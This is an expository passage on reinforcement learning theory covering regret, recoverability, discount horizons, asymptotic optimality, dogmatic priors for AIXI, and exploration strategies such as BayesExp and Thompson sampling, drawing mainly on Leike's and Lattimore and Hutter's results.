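So far the agent has known its environment. An agent that has to learn it can also make mistakes, some of them permanent. Leike shows this with a pair of environments from Hutter's work. In one, taking action α first leads to a reward of 0 forever, and taking β first leads to a reward of 1 forever. In the other, the actions are swapped. An agent that starts with α has a regret of m in the first environment, and an agent that starts with β has the same regret in the second, so no policy has sublinear regret in both.

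Leike rules out such traps with a condition called recoverability. One agent follows the optimal discounted policy from the start, and another switches to it at step t after following any policy, however bad, for the first t − 1 steps. The environment is recoverable if the largest possible difference between their expected values from step t onward tends to zero as t grows.

Under this condition, Leike proves that an agent has sublinear regret if it is asymptotically optimal in mean, meaning that the expected gap between its discounted value and the best achievable one tends to zero. The result also requires that the discount weights are positive and never increase, and that the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Geometric discounting meets all three requirements.

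A constant horizon makes recoverability very hard to satisfy. Suppose that after a mistake the agent gets zero reward for ten steps before it is back to earning 1 per step. With γ = 0.99, those ten steps carry 9.6% of the remaining weight at every age, so the loss from the mistake does not shrink as the agent ages. To be recoverable, the environment would have to let the agent recover faster and faster as it grew older. With the weights e^(−√t)/√t, whose horizon grows with the square root of age, the same ten steps carry about 5% of the weight at age 10,000 and 0.5% at age one million. Leike notes that with any growing horizon, a finite-state environment is recoverable if the agent can always get from any state it could keep revisiting to any other such state.

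The job with the 69-step setup fails the recoverability condition because completing the setup, a mistake under the discounted objective, unexpectedly puts the agent in a better position. With γ = 0.99, the optimal discounted policy keeps the job and leaves the agent with a value of 0.5, while a policy that completes the setup leaves it with a value of 1. This gap of 0.5 never closes. The agent that keeps the job is trivially asymptotically optimal, since it follows the optimal discounted policy from the first step, but its regret is still linear. With the weights e^(−√t)/√t, the environment becomes recoverable. The agent then starts the setup after about 2,540 steps, and its regret levels off at about 1,270 units.

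Low regret does not imply asymptotic optimality either. In one of Leike's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between a reward of 0 and a reward of 1, and picks 0 only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Over 100,000 steps it loses only 17 units of reward. But with γ = 0.99, its value falls short of the optimum by at least 0.01 at each of those steps, and because they recur forever, its value never converges to the optimum.

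### When planning less far ahead earns more

An agent that plans over a short horizon can also score higher than one that plans over a long horizon, even when the score counts distant rewards. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) separates the discount factor used to score an agent from the one it plans with. The agent estimates a model of its environment from data and then plans as if the model were exact, a method known as certainty equivalence. If the model is inaccurate, the agent can score higher by planning with a smaller discount factor than the one used to score it.

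Their explanation is overfitting. With the rewards fixed, only one policy can be optimal at γ = 0, barring ties, because the agent takes the highest immediate reward whatever the transition probabilities are. The set of policies that could be optimal under some transition probabilities never shrinks as γ rises, and near 1 it generally includes at least |A|^(|S|−2) of the |A|^|S| possible policies, where |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states. With ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 out of 1,024. A far-sighted planner therefore has more ways to pick a policy that looks good only because of errors in the model.

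Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random MDPs of that size, scored at γ = 0.99. For each MDP, they generated 1,000 data sets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 short runs of random actions. An intermediate planning factor often did best, and the best factor rose with the amount of data. They also prove an upper bound on the loss. One term of the bound shrinks as the planning factor approaches the scoring factor, and the other grows with the number of candidate policies and shrinks with more data. The bound explains the direction of the effect but gives little information about its size. At γ = 0.99 with ten states and two actions, the bound falls below the largest possible loss only after roughly 250,000 samples of each state-action pair.

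Later work found the same pattern. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that the set of candidate policies seems to grow gradually with the planning factor γ, which makes γ a usable control. *HaM-World* (2026) varied how far a planner looked ahead with a learned model on four control tasks. The best distance was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. At 20 steps, return was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the planner's usual setting on three of the four tasks.

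These results don't justify a permanently short horizon. In Jiang and colleagues' bound, the advantage of a shorter horizon disappears as the model improves, so an agent that keeps learning should gradually plan further ahead. With an exact model, a shorter horizon saves computation but may lower the score and can't raise it. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, study how large that loss can be.

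They also do not carry over directly to an idealised Bayesian agent, because AIXI does not treat a single estimate as the truth. After one success in one trial, a certainty-equivalence planner puts the chance of success at 100%, whereas a Bayesian who began with a uniform prior puts it at two-thirds. AIXI picks the best policy for its whole mixture, and the policies it compares include every policy that a shorter horizon would have produced. So, on average over its prior, it cannot gain by planning with a shorter horizon than the one used to score it. *POMRL* (2022) found an intermediate case in which giving more weight to a correct prior reduced a learner's loss and lengthened its best planning horizon.

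With a bad prior, a short horizon can still earn an agent more reward than a long one in a particular environment. Leike describes a prior under which AIXI is convinced that any departure from a given policy will bring zero reward forever. If that policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, a far-sighted AIXI sticks to it and does worse than random guessing. With a horizon of one step, AIXI learns to predict the sequence, because the punishment it expects would come after that step.

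## Why a Bayesian agent with a bounded horizon can fail to learn

A Bayesian agent such as AIXI explores only if it expects to make up the reward it loses by exploring within its horizon. If its horizon never grows, it may decide at every time step that exploring isn't worth it, and so never find out that it was wrong.

### What counts as learning to act optimally

Let μ be the true environment. At any step, one can compare the value V_μ^π of the agent's policy from the present history onward with the best achievable value V_μ^* from the same history. The gap V_μ^* − V_μ^π is never negative. An agent is asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if this gap tends to zero whichever member of the class is the true one. Because the history depends on chance, there are several ways for the gap to tend to zero, which Leike defines as follows:

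- Strong asymptotic optimality: the gap tends to zero with probability 1.
- Asymptotic optimality in mean: the expected gap tends to zero. Since the gap lies between 0 and 1, this is the same as requiring that the chance of a gap above ε tends to zero for every ε.
- Weak asymptotic optimality: the average of the gaps over all steps so far tends to zero with probability 1.

Strong optimality implies both weak optimality and optimality in mean, but neither of those implies the other. The agent that picks a reward of 0 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on is weakly optimal, because the fraction of steps on which it makes a mistake tends to zero. It isn't optimal in mean, because each mistake reopens the gap between its value and the optimal value. Lattimore and Hutter, who introduced the strong and weak forms, believe that an agent must be allowed occasional serious mistakes like these to learn the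 true environment.

All these standards are lenient in two ways. First, they evaluate the agent from its current situation, so they don't count past disasters. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) points out that an agent in a trap may earn very little, but the optimal policy from inside the trap would do just as poorly, so the gap is zero. Second, they use the agent's own discounting, so an agent that knowingly refuses the 69-step setup has no gap either. A gap that persists therefore means that the agent is passing up something it would want, under its own discounting, if it knew the facts.

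### A test that the agent never takes

Suppose a safe option pays 0.8 at every step. The agent can also run a test that takes n steps and pays nothing in the meantime. With probability 0.5 the test reveals an option that pays 1 per step from then on, and otherwise the agent goes back to the safe option. With geometric discounting, the test is worth

γ^n × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.9γ^n,

and the agent runs it only if this exceeds 0.8, so γ^n must be above 8/9. At γ = 0.99, that allows a test of at most 11 steps.

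The agent faces the same calculation at step 1,000,000 as at step 1. The safe option gives a reward of 0.8 whether or not the better one exists, so using it for a million steps leaves the odds even, and the horizon stays the same too.

Suppose the better option does exist and the test takes 12 steps. An agent that knew this would run the test, because its value of 0.99^12, about 0.886, exceeds the 0.8 that the uninformed agent gets by refusing. This gap of 0.086 never closes, and a gap persists for every test of 12 to 22 steps. From 23 steps on, even the informed agent refuses, so the gap is zero. The uninformed agent then counts as asymptotically optimal, although it still forgoes 0.2 units per step in the long run. Therefore, only refusals of tests of 12 to 22 steps are failures to learn, while refusals of longer tests are of the same kind as the refused setups in the known environment.

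With quadratic weights, a share t/(t+n) of the remaining weight lies beyond the test. This share exceeds 8/9 once t is greater than 8n. From then on, the agent would rather run the test at once than never run it, however long the test is. If it can choose when to run the test, it waits until about t = 16.5n, because the unrewarded steps carry less weight later.

The prior probability of one half was generous. If the agent gives the better option a probability p, the condition becomes γ^n > 1/(1 + p/4) for a geometric discount and t > 4n/p for the quadratic one:

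| Prior probability p | Longest test, γ = 0.99 | Longest test, γ = 0.999 | Quadratic: accepts after age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 223 | 4n |
| 0.5 | 11 | 117 | 8n |
| 0.1 | 2 | 24 | 40n |
| 0.01 | 0 | 2 | 400n |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 4,000n |

With γ = 0.99, an agent that gives the better option less than about a 4% chance will not take even one step to look for it. Probabilities this small are common under AIXI's prior, where a few extra bits of program length produce them. With the quadratic discount, a small probability delays the test but does not rule it out.

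Leike proves that a Bayesian agent's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value while it follows that policy. A bounded horizon makes this easier, because it is then enough for the agent's forecasts to become accurate for any fixed number of steps ahead. The agent that refuses therefore learns correctly that the safe option is worth 0.8, but it never learns the value of the action it doesn't take.

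### Hutter's self-optimising theorem

In 2002, Hutter asked which classes of environments a Bayesian agent can learn. Some classes may be so varied that no policy does well in every environment, so the agent can learn a class only if some policies come close to the optimum in all of its environments. Hutter proved that this condition is also sufficient. If such policies exist, the Bayesian policy does as well as they do in the limit, even if nobody knows what they are.

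The proof compares two policies at step t. Let V_ν^B be the value of the Bayesian policy in environment ν and V_ν^C the value of a comparison policy, which may be a different one at every step. The weights w_ν are the agent's current beliefs. The value of any policy in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the separate environments, and the Bayesian policy has the highest value in the mixture by definition. Its average shortfall therefore cannot exceed the comparison policy's:

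Σ_ν w_ν (V_ν^* − V_ν^B) ≤ Σ_ν w_ν (V_ν^* − V_ν^C).

Call the right-hand side Δ_t. Every term on the left is at least zero, so the term for the true environment μ alone is no larger than Δ_t. Dividing by its weight gives

V_μ^* − V_μ^B ≤ Δ_t / w_μ.

If the true environment has a weight of 0.01 and the comparison policies fall short by 0.0001 on average, the Bayesian agent is within 0.01 of the optimum.

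It remains to show that the right-hand side tends to zero. The comparison policies' shortfall tends to zero in each environment by assumption. A finite number of environments carry nearly all the weight, and the rest add little because no shortfall exceeds 1, so Δ_t tends to zero. This would not be enough if the weight w_μ also tended to zero. But the starting value of w_μ divided by its current value equals the probability that the mixture assigned to the percepts so far divided by the probability that μ assigned to them. If μ is the true environment, the expected value of this ratio never rises from one step to the next. A non-negative quantity with this property converges to a finite limit with probability 1, so w_μ does not tend to zero.

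Leike writes that the theorem has caused great confusion because Hutter's later statement of it does not specify whose history it refers to. The comparison policies must be nearly optimal from the history that the Bayesian agent has produced. Most learning algorithms are guaranteed only to do well after their own history, which includes their exploration. When such an algorithm is the comparison, the theorem implies only that a Bayesian agent would act well if it took over after the algorithm had explored. *A Model-Free Universal AI* accordingly describes the property as off-policy optimality.

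In the test example, the Bayesian agent has only ever chosen the safe option. A comparison policy that starts from this history has no more information than the agent, so it would have to run the test itself and still lose almost nothing. No policy can do this at γ = 0.99, because a 12-step test uses up 11.4% of the remaining value at every age.

### Ergodic environments and a growing horizon

Hutter applied the theorem to ergodic MDPs. An MDP is ergodic in his sense if some policy visits every state infinitely often, so the agent can always get back to where it was and no mistake is final. (Leike's definition is stricter and requires this of every policy.)

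The comparison policy for step k ignores the past. It acts at random for a while, estimates the transition probabilities from what it observes, and then follows the best policy for those estimates. In an ergodic MDP with |S| states, |A| actions and smallest non-zero transition probability T, random actions lead from any state to any other within |S| − 1 steps with a probability of at least (T/|A|)^(|S|−1). The number of times the policy samples each transition therefore grows in proportion to the length of the random phase, and the error of its estimates shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of that length.

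The random phase has to become ever longer for the estimates to converge, and yet it must cost a vanishing share of the value. Hutter shows that both are possible if

γ_(k+1)/γ_k → 1.

Neighbouring steps then have almost equal weight late in the agent's life, so the share of the remaining weight in any fixed number of steps shrinks towards zero as the agent ages. The random phase can therefore lengthen and still take up a negligible share, provided it lengthens slowly enough. With quadratic weights, 1,000 random steps at age one million use only 0.1% of the remaining weight.

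The Bayesian agent is therefore self-optimising under such a discount for any finite or countable class of ergodic MDPs and any prior that gives each MDP some weight. Since the comparison policies do not depend on the past, they do equally well after every history, including the Bayesian agent's own. Hutter described this as the first purely Bayesian self-optimising policy for ergodic MDPs that did not need a horizon chosen in advance.

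Another version drops discounting and gives the agent a fixed lifetime of m steps. If the comparison policy explores for about m^(2/3) steps, it loses about m^(−1/3) of the total reward to exploration and about as much again to errors in its estimates. When the class is finite, the Bayesian agent's average reward approaches the optimum at least this fast, up to a constant that depends on the environment. For a lifetime of one million steps, m^(−1/3) is 1%, but the constant can be enormous. With ten states, two actions and no chance events, the lower bound on the probability of reaching a given state within nine steps is only 1 in 512. This version also describes a separate agent designed for each m, rather than one agent that improves with age.

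Geometric discounting violates the condition, because γ_(k+1)/γ_k equals γ at every age. With γ = 0.99, a random phase of 100 steps uses up 63% of the remaining value, and one of 1,000 steps uses up all but 0.004%, however old the agent is. The proof therefore no longer applies, but its conclusion could still be true. Leike briefly remarks that the converse holds: with a bounded horizon, the Bayesian agent is not asymptotically optimal in the class of ergodic MDPs, because a "dogmatic" prior can lock it in.

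### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct a prior that makes AIXI follow almost any chosen policy. They prove that for any computable policy π, universal mixture ξ and small ε > 0, there is another universal mixture ξ′ under which the action π prescribes is the only optimal one. This holds as long as the agent has followed π so far and π's value under ξ is still above ε.

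The construction uses one extra environment, which behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π and gives reward 0 forever after the first deviation. The new mixture gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the old mixture ξ a weight of ε/2. (Universal priors may sum to less than 1.) After rescaling, the extra environment has weight 1/(1 + ε) and ξ has weight ε/(1 + ε).

While the agent obeys, the two parts make identical predictions, so no percept changes these shares. A deviation earns nothing in the punishing environment and at most 1 under ξ, so its value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is below ε. Obeying is worth more than ε, so the agent keeps obeying. With ε = 0.01, the agent gives the punishment a probability of about 99%, and it keeps any policy it expects to earn more than 0.01 per step. It might always pull a lever that gives a reward of 0.02 and never try the one beside it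 that gives a reward of 1.

This prior is not obviously stranger than others. The length of a program depends on the programming language (formally, on a universal Turing machine), so choosing a universal prior means choosing a language. Leike calculates that, for ε = 0.01, every ordinary program needs at most seven extra bits in the dogmatic language. In pure prediction, changing the language adds at most a constant number of errors. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no comparable guarantee, because an agent that never deviates doesn't collect the evidence that would correct it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still uses the dogmatic prior as its main example of why AIXI, though self-optimising, does not learn to act optimally in general.

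The theorem holds whether the horizon is short or long, and for quadratic weights as well as geometric ones, because a permanent punishment lasts through any horizon. It does depend on a class of environments that includes permanent punishment, which cannot occur in an ergodic MDP.

### A temporary penalty that works like a permanent one

Leike's remark therefore requires a dogmatic prior without an eternal punishment, which a simple example can provide. Suppose the agent receives a reward of b per step at home. It assigns 1% probability to an environment in which going out leads immediately to a place that gives a reward of 1 per step, and from which it can return home at any time. It assigns the other 99% to an environment in which going out brings L steps of zero reward and then returns it home. Both environments are ergodic, since an agent that keeps going out and coming back visits every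 state repeatedly.

Going out is worth 0.01 + 0.99 × b × γ^L, and staying is worth b. At γ = 0.99, the agent stays at home forever if home pays more than the following amounts:

| Length of the penalty | Home pay above which the agent never leaves |
|---|---|
| 2 steps | 0.337 |
| 10 steps | 0.096 |
| 100 steps | 0.016 |
| 459 steps | 0.0101 |
| Permanent | 0.0100 |

A penalty lasting 459 steps, the agent's effective horizon for ε = 1%, deters it almost as much as a permanent one. If staying home gives a reward of 0.5 per step and the good environment is the true one, the agent could get 1 per step immediately by leaving, but it stays. Because staying home produces the same percepts in both environments, its beliefs never change, and its value remains 0.5 below the optimum at every time step.

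An agent with quadratic weights and the same prior eventually leaves. With b = 0.5 and a penalty of 459 steps, it begins at about step 45,000 to prefer leaving at once over staying forever. Because it can choose when to leave, it waits until about step 90,000. A longer penalty or a smaller chance of the good environment would delay leaving further, but by Hutter's result no prior over ergodic MDPs can delay it forever.

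Raising γ to 0.99998 would also be enough to make the geometric agent explore in this example. But for any fixed γ below 1, some prior over ergodic MDPs has a long enough penalty, or a low enough chance of the good environment, to stop the agent from exploring.

### Finite lifetimes

A fixed lifetime of m steps allows even stronger constructions, such as Leike and Hutter's indifference prior, which makes every policy optimal. When the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, every program in the language that defines this prior begins with a string of m bits, and the machine flips each of the agent's first m actions if the matching bit is 1. The prior gives all such strings equal weight, so whatever the agent does, the underlying environment receives actions distributed like fair coin tosses. The agent therefore expects the same rewards from every action, and what it does depends only on how it breaks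 ties.

Leike and Hutter concede that this prior is unnatural, since its shortest program is longer than m bits. For an agent that lives 1,000 steps, even the simplest environment would need a program of more than 1,000 bits. The prior also has to fit the lifetime, because extending the lifetime without changing the prior makes the later actions matter again.

When the lifetime is finite, the dogmatic construction gives, for every deterministic policy, a prior under which that policy is the only optimal one for all m steps. The condition that the policy must keep earning more than ε is no longer needed. Only finitely many histories fit into m steps, and the policy has positive expected value after each, so one can choose an ε below the smallest of these values.

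If the agent's lifetime has no last step, the result holds approximately. For any computable policy and any tolerance, there is a prior under which AIXI's value at the start of its life is within that tolerance of the policy's in every environment. AIXI only has to copy the policy until the discount weight on the remaining steps falls below the tolerance. With γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 1%, 459 steps are enough.

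These results make AIXI's optimality on average less meaningful. *From AGI to ASI* describes that guarantee as the basis of the Legg–Hutter score, which measures intelligence by averaging an agent's value over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. Leike and Hutter show that an AIXI with one universal prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the score is computed with a different universal prior.

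These results do not show that Bayesian agents with finite lifetimes usually behave badly. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) studies bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options ("arms") with fixed but unknown average rewards. The paper bounds the regret of a simple rule that gives each arm an index and pulls the arm with the highest one. For two arms, it proves that the same bounds hold for the fully Bayesian agent. That agent's prior over each arm's average is a bell curve, which gives it no reason to fear that trying an arm will ruin its future.

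### Failure without a strange prior

An agent with a bounded horizon can fail to learn even when its prior is sensible rather than dogmatic, as a small bandit problem shows. One arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 1 with a fixed probability and 0 otherwise, and the agent considers it equally likely that this probability is 0.6 or 0.4. There are no traps or penalties, and every pull of the uncertain arm gives some evidence about it.

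Each success multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. With γ = 0.99, the best Bayesian policy is to keep pulling the uncertain arm until failures outnumber successes by six. The odds have then fallen to about 1 to 11, and another trial is no longer worth the expected loss of reward. The agent switches to the safe arm and never returns, because pulling the safe arm gives it no information about the uncertain one. If the uncertain arm's success probability is in fact 0.6, the chance that failures ever outnumber successes by six is (0.4/0.6)^6, or about 8.8%. At γ = 0.999, the agent keeps pulling until failures outnumber successes by eleven, which reduces the chance of switching to about 1.2%, but this chance is above zero for every γ below 1.

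Economists and statisticians call this effect incomplete learning. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), a survey, traces it to a 1974 result by Rothschild for two arms with binary rewards. It credits Banks and Sundaram with a version for general reward distributions in 1992, and Brezzi and Lai with a further generalisation in 2000. The survey stresses that the result holds only with discounting. In 1981, Kelly proved that the corresponding undiscounted rule leads to complete learning.

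The bounded horizon causes this failure, since the prior gives the hypotheses equal weight and includes the true one. An agent with quadratic discount weights can have the same bad luck and stop trying the uncertain arm for a time, but its horizon grows until an 8% chance that the arm is better justifies trying it again. A growing horizon is not enough for AIXI, because its class includes environments with permanent punishments, and whatever its prior, it fails to learn in some computable environment. Some agents can learn even with a bounded horizon. *A Model-Free Universal AI* proves that an agent with geometric discounting can come within any chosen ε of the optimum if it occasionally takes a random action.

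## Horizons that grow too fast, and agents that explore by rule

A growing horizon lets a Bayesian agent learn every ergodic MDP, but it gives no such guarantee over all computable environments. In 2010 Laurent Orseau proved that a Bayesian agent with all computable environments in its class fails to learn at least one of them, whatever prior and computable discount function it uses. His theorem refutes two conjectures about AIXI in this class. Lattimore and Hutter report that Hutter had conjectured it was weakly optimal, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions a conjecture that it was strongly optimal.

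### How a Bayesian agent stops exploring

Leike gives a short proof using an environment μ with two actions. Taking β gives a reward of 1/2 and leaves the state unchanged. Taking α at step t starts a trip that lasts H_t(1/t) steps, gives no reward and ends where it began. The rewards after the trip carry at most 1/t of the discount weight, so an agent that takes α at step t has a value of at most 1/t, while taking β forever has value 1/2.

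Suppose the agent made infinitely many trips. A Bayesian agent learns the true value of its own policy, so at the start of a late trip it would expect almost no reward. But taking β forever would be a better plan. Nothing the agent sees in μ contradicts μ, so the weight of μ never falls below its prior weight w, and this plan is worth at least w/2 in the mixture. With w = 1/1,000, the agent never chooses a plan that it values at less than 1/2,000. Once its estimates are accurate and it is older than about 2,000 steps, it makes no more trips.

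Let t_0 be a step after the last trip. A second environment is identical to μ until t_0, but from then on taking α gives a reward of 1 at every step. The agent sees the same things it would see in μ, so it keeps taking β and stays 1/2 below the optimum at every later step. The agent therefore isn't even weakly optimal.

A longer horizon does not help, because the trip lengthens with it. At age 1,000, the trip lasts 688 steps for γ = 0.99 and 999,000 steps for quadratic weights. The discount function has to be computable only so that a program can calculate the trip's length. The argument works for every prior that gives each computable environment some weight, whereas the dogmatic-prior argument requires a badly chosen prior. The environment in which the agent fails still depends on the prior.

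Orseau calls this the good enough effect. *From AGI to ASI* describes it more favourably, saying that AIXI stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about its environment. In the proof, however, the agent never becomes certain what α would do after t_0. It stops because it expects another trip to lose more reward than it would gain. *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), the journal version of Orseau's work, concludes that AIXI's behaviour can be suboptimal and still be the most rational. That is a fair defence when α changes at an arbitrary date that nothing in the agent's experience indicates. The conclusion also means that an agent that learns every computable environment has to explore more than its own expected reward justifies.

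### Rewards behind a long detour

In 2011, Lattimore and Hutter asked whether any agent, Bayesian or not, could do better. Their impossibility results apply to deterministic computable environments and to deterministic policies, which assign one action to each history.

No such policy is strongly optimal under a computable discount function. Suppose that the action "up" pays 1/2 and "down" pays nothing, so that a strongly optimal agent's value must approach 1/2. If the agent takes "down" for so long that those steps carry a quarter of the discount weight, its value at the start of the run is at most 3/8, so it can make only finitely many such runs. A second environment is identical except that, after the last of these runs, one more would unlock a reward of 1 for every later "down". The agent never makes that run, so it never discovers the reward. Its value stays at or below 1/2, while unlocking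 the reward would be worth about 3/4.

With γ = 0.99, a run of 29 steps carries a quarter of the weight. The agent would have to keep testing runs of 29 "downs" forever, and each test would again push its value well below 1/2. To be strongly optimal, a deterministic agent must therefore stop exploring, and the environment can then change without the agent noticing.

Weak optimality is easier to achieve, because only the average gap has to vanish and the agent can test less and less often. Under quadratic weights, γ_k = 1/(k(k+1)), it is still impossible. Suppose "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 1/4. At age t, half of the remaining weight lies within the next t steps, so the test is now a run of "down" from step t to step 2t, which is half of the agent's life by the time the run ends. Lattimore and Hutter calculate that this run lowers the average value over the first 2t steps to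 more than 1/64 below the optimum, so a weakly optimal agent can make only finitely many such runs.

As before, let one more run unlock a reward of 1. An agent that starts the run gets 1/4 on half of the weight and 1 on the other half:

1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1 = 5/8.

The agent that doesn't make the run gets at most 1/2. From some point on, its value is at least 1/8 too low at every step, and so is the average.

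Lattimore and Hutter expected the same of other discounts whose horizon grows in proportion to age, and Lattimore's later work confirmed this. According to Leike, no deterministic policy is weakly optimal in all computable environments unless the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age, a condition no power discount meets.

### Exploring in bursts

Under geometric discounting, a weakly optimal policy does exist. Lattimore and Hutter's agent has a list of all deterministic computable environments and normally acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. At step n it also starts, with probability 1/n, a burst of exploration that lasts log n steps, during which it picks each action by a coin flip. (A fixed but incomputable random sequence can replace the coin, which makes the policy deterministic.)

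The agent changes its model only finitely often. It never returns to an environment that a percept has contradicted, and no percept contradicts the true one, so its search ends at the true environment or earlier on the list. Suppose it ends at a wrong environment whose best policy does badly enough in the true one to keep the agent from being optimal on average. Then infinitely many bursts start at moments when following the true environment's best policy for about h steps would expose the error, where h is the effective horizon for some small tolerance. With two actions, the coin flips match that policy with probability 2^(−h−1). Since h is constant, every burst has the same chance of matching, so with probability 1 some burst succeeds. The agent then drops the wrong model, which contradicts the assumption that its search had ended.

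The bursts take up little of the agent's time. In its first million steps, the agent starts about 14 of them on average and spends roughly 100 steps exploring, and the share of time spent exploring keeps shrinking. If the horizon grew in proportion to age, each burst would have to last about as long as the agent's whole life so far, and that share could not shrink. Lattimore and Hutter expected their method to extend to horizons that grow no faster than the logarithm of age. The existence result also depends on discounting. It fails if the environments instead limit total reward to 1, although the impossibility results still hold.

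Bursts can take a very long time to become as long as the effective horizon. With γ = 0.9, the effective horizon for ε = 1% is 44 steps, and a burst reaches that length only after about 10^19 steps. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is 459 steps, and reaching it takes about 10^199 steps.

No computer can run this agent either, because no program can produce the list of environments. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that no deterministic program is weakly optimal, under any discount function. For each program there is an environment that runs a copy of it and gives a reward of 1 only for an action the program does not choose, so the program gets 0 forever when it could have gotten 1. They point out that this environment is about as complex as the agent, so it is a problem mainly in an adversarial world, such as one that contains another learning agent. For smaller classes, such as finite-state MDPs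 with deterministic transitions and rational rewards, a program with access to random numbers can carry out their policy.

### Why Hutter's growth condition still holds

Hutter's theorem for ergodic MDPs requires a growing horizon and does not cover geometric discounting. Lattimore and Hutter prove a positive result with geometric discounting and an impossibility result with a growing horizon. The results are compatible because they concern different environments and different agents.

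As the horizon grows, exploring an ergodic MDP takes up a smaller and smaller share of it. In some other computable environments, the necessary exploration grows as fast as the horizon. At age one million, an agent with quadratic weights needs a run of a million steps to unlock the reward. That run uses half the remaining weight, the same share as when the agent was young.

Hutter's Bayesian agent explores only when it expects to gain from it, but the agent with bursts explores regardless, so it can learn with γ = 0.99 where a Bayesian agent does not. However, Lattimore and Hutter note that it cannot have Hutter's self-optimising property, which requires convergence on every history. The agent with bursts has to choose its own actions, because a history that someone else produced might contain no bursts.

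Finally, each agent competes with the best policy under its own discounting, and a short-sighted optimum is easier to match. In the environment where a run from step t to step 2t unlocks the reward, an agent with γ = 0.99 that is older than about 110 steps would not make the run even if it knew about the reward, so taking "up" forever counts as optimal. For an agent with quadratic weights, the same behaviour counts as a failure at every age. Either agent, if it always takes "up", earns 1/2 per step and forgoes another 1/2 per step forever. Weak optimality under geometric discounting is therefore an achievement in exploration, but it does not recover rewards beyond the horizon.

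### BayesExp and Thompson sampling

Leike concludes from environments of this kind that any asymptotically optimal agent must explore infinitely often, each time for an entire effective horizon. Two agents explore this way without Lattimore and Hutter's coin flips.

BayesExp, which Lattimore introduced in 2013, adds an exploration rule to a Bayesian agent. The agent follows the Bayesian policy unless it expects some policy to yield more information about the environment than a threshold ε_t. It then follows the most informative policy for the whole horizon H_t(ε_t). BayesExp is weakly optimal if the horizon never shrinks with age and the thresholds fall towards zero slowly enough that H_t(ε_t)/ε_t grows more slowly than t. Such thresholds exist whenever the horizon grows more slowly than age.

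One can read the ratio H_t(ε_t)/ε_t as a time budget for exploration. If there is a limited amount to learn and each phase of exploration brings at least ε_t of it, the number of phases is at most proportional to 1/ε_t, and together they last about H_t(ε_t)/ε_t steps. With the weights e^(−√t)/√t and a threshold of 1%, the budget is 92% of the agent's age at one million steps and 0.9% at ten billion. With quadratic weights, it is 9,900 times the agent's age at every age.

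Thompson sampling draws one environment at random according to the agent's current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for an effective horizon, and then draws again. Leike proves that it is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class of environments, with no condition on the discount function.

If the drawn environment overestimates the true reward, the agent receives less than predicted and corrects its beliefs. If it underestimates the reward, the agent may learn nothing from following that environment's best policy. But the agent also keeps drawing environments whose best policy works well in the true one, and the higher rewards it then receives are evidence against the environments that predicted too little.

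A Thompson sampler and a Bayesian agent behave differently in the earlier choice between a safe option that pays 0.8 and a test for a better one. With γ = 0.99 and a prior probability of 0.001 for the better option, the Bayesian agent never runs even a one-step test. The Thompson sampler draws the world with the better option about once in 1,000 draws, and then runs the test if it takes no more than 22 steps. If the sampler follows each draw for 459 steps, it first runs the test after about 459,000 steps on average.

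With quadratic weights, the same agent draws far less often. At a tolerance of 1%, it follows each draw for 99 times its current age, so its age multiplies by 100 between draws. After a thousand draws, it would be about 10^2,000 steps old. Optimality in mean places no condition on the horizon, but a horizon that grows in proportion to age gives the agent almost no chances to draw again. Leike also derives sublinear regret for Thompson sampling in recoverable environments, but that result requires the horizon to grow more slowly than age. Otherwise, the agent might spend a constant share of its time exploring.

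This much exploration can be a bad choice by the Bayesian agent's own standard. In one of Leike's examples, the first arm of a bandit gives a reward slightly below 1, one of n other arms gives 1, and the rest give nothing. With n = 1,000, γ = 0.99 and a reward of 0.995 from the first arm, the Bayesian agent pulls that arm forever and loses 0.005 per step. A Thompson sampler tries about 500 arms on average before it finds the best one. If it draws a new sample after every step, it loses about 500 units of reward and needs 100,000 steps to make up for them. If it keeps each sample for 459 steps, it loses about 230,000 units and needs about 46 million steps.

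Traps make exploration even more dangerous. An unexplored action may lead to a trap or to a hidden reward, and an agent that learns every computable environment has to find out which. Leike concludes that an agent in this class of environments either gets caught in a trap or fails to be asymptotically optimal, a formulation he credits to Toby Ord.

### Strong optimality with the help of chance

Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, because it commits to each draw for more than one step. In Leike's counterexample, the agent can earn 1/2 per step by staying put, or take two unrewarded steps to check whether a better reward has become available. An agent that knew there was nothing to find would turn back after the first step. The Thompson sampler takes the second step anyway, which lowers its value by (γ − γ²)/2, or about 0.005 for γ = 0.99. It does this infinitely often, so its value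 does not converge to the optimal value. Leike expected that drawing again at every step could give strong optimality under strong assumptions on the discount function, but considered this very inefficient in practice.

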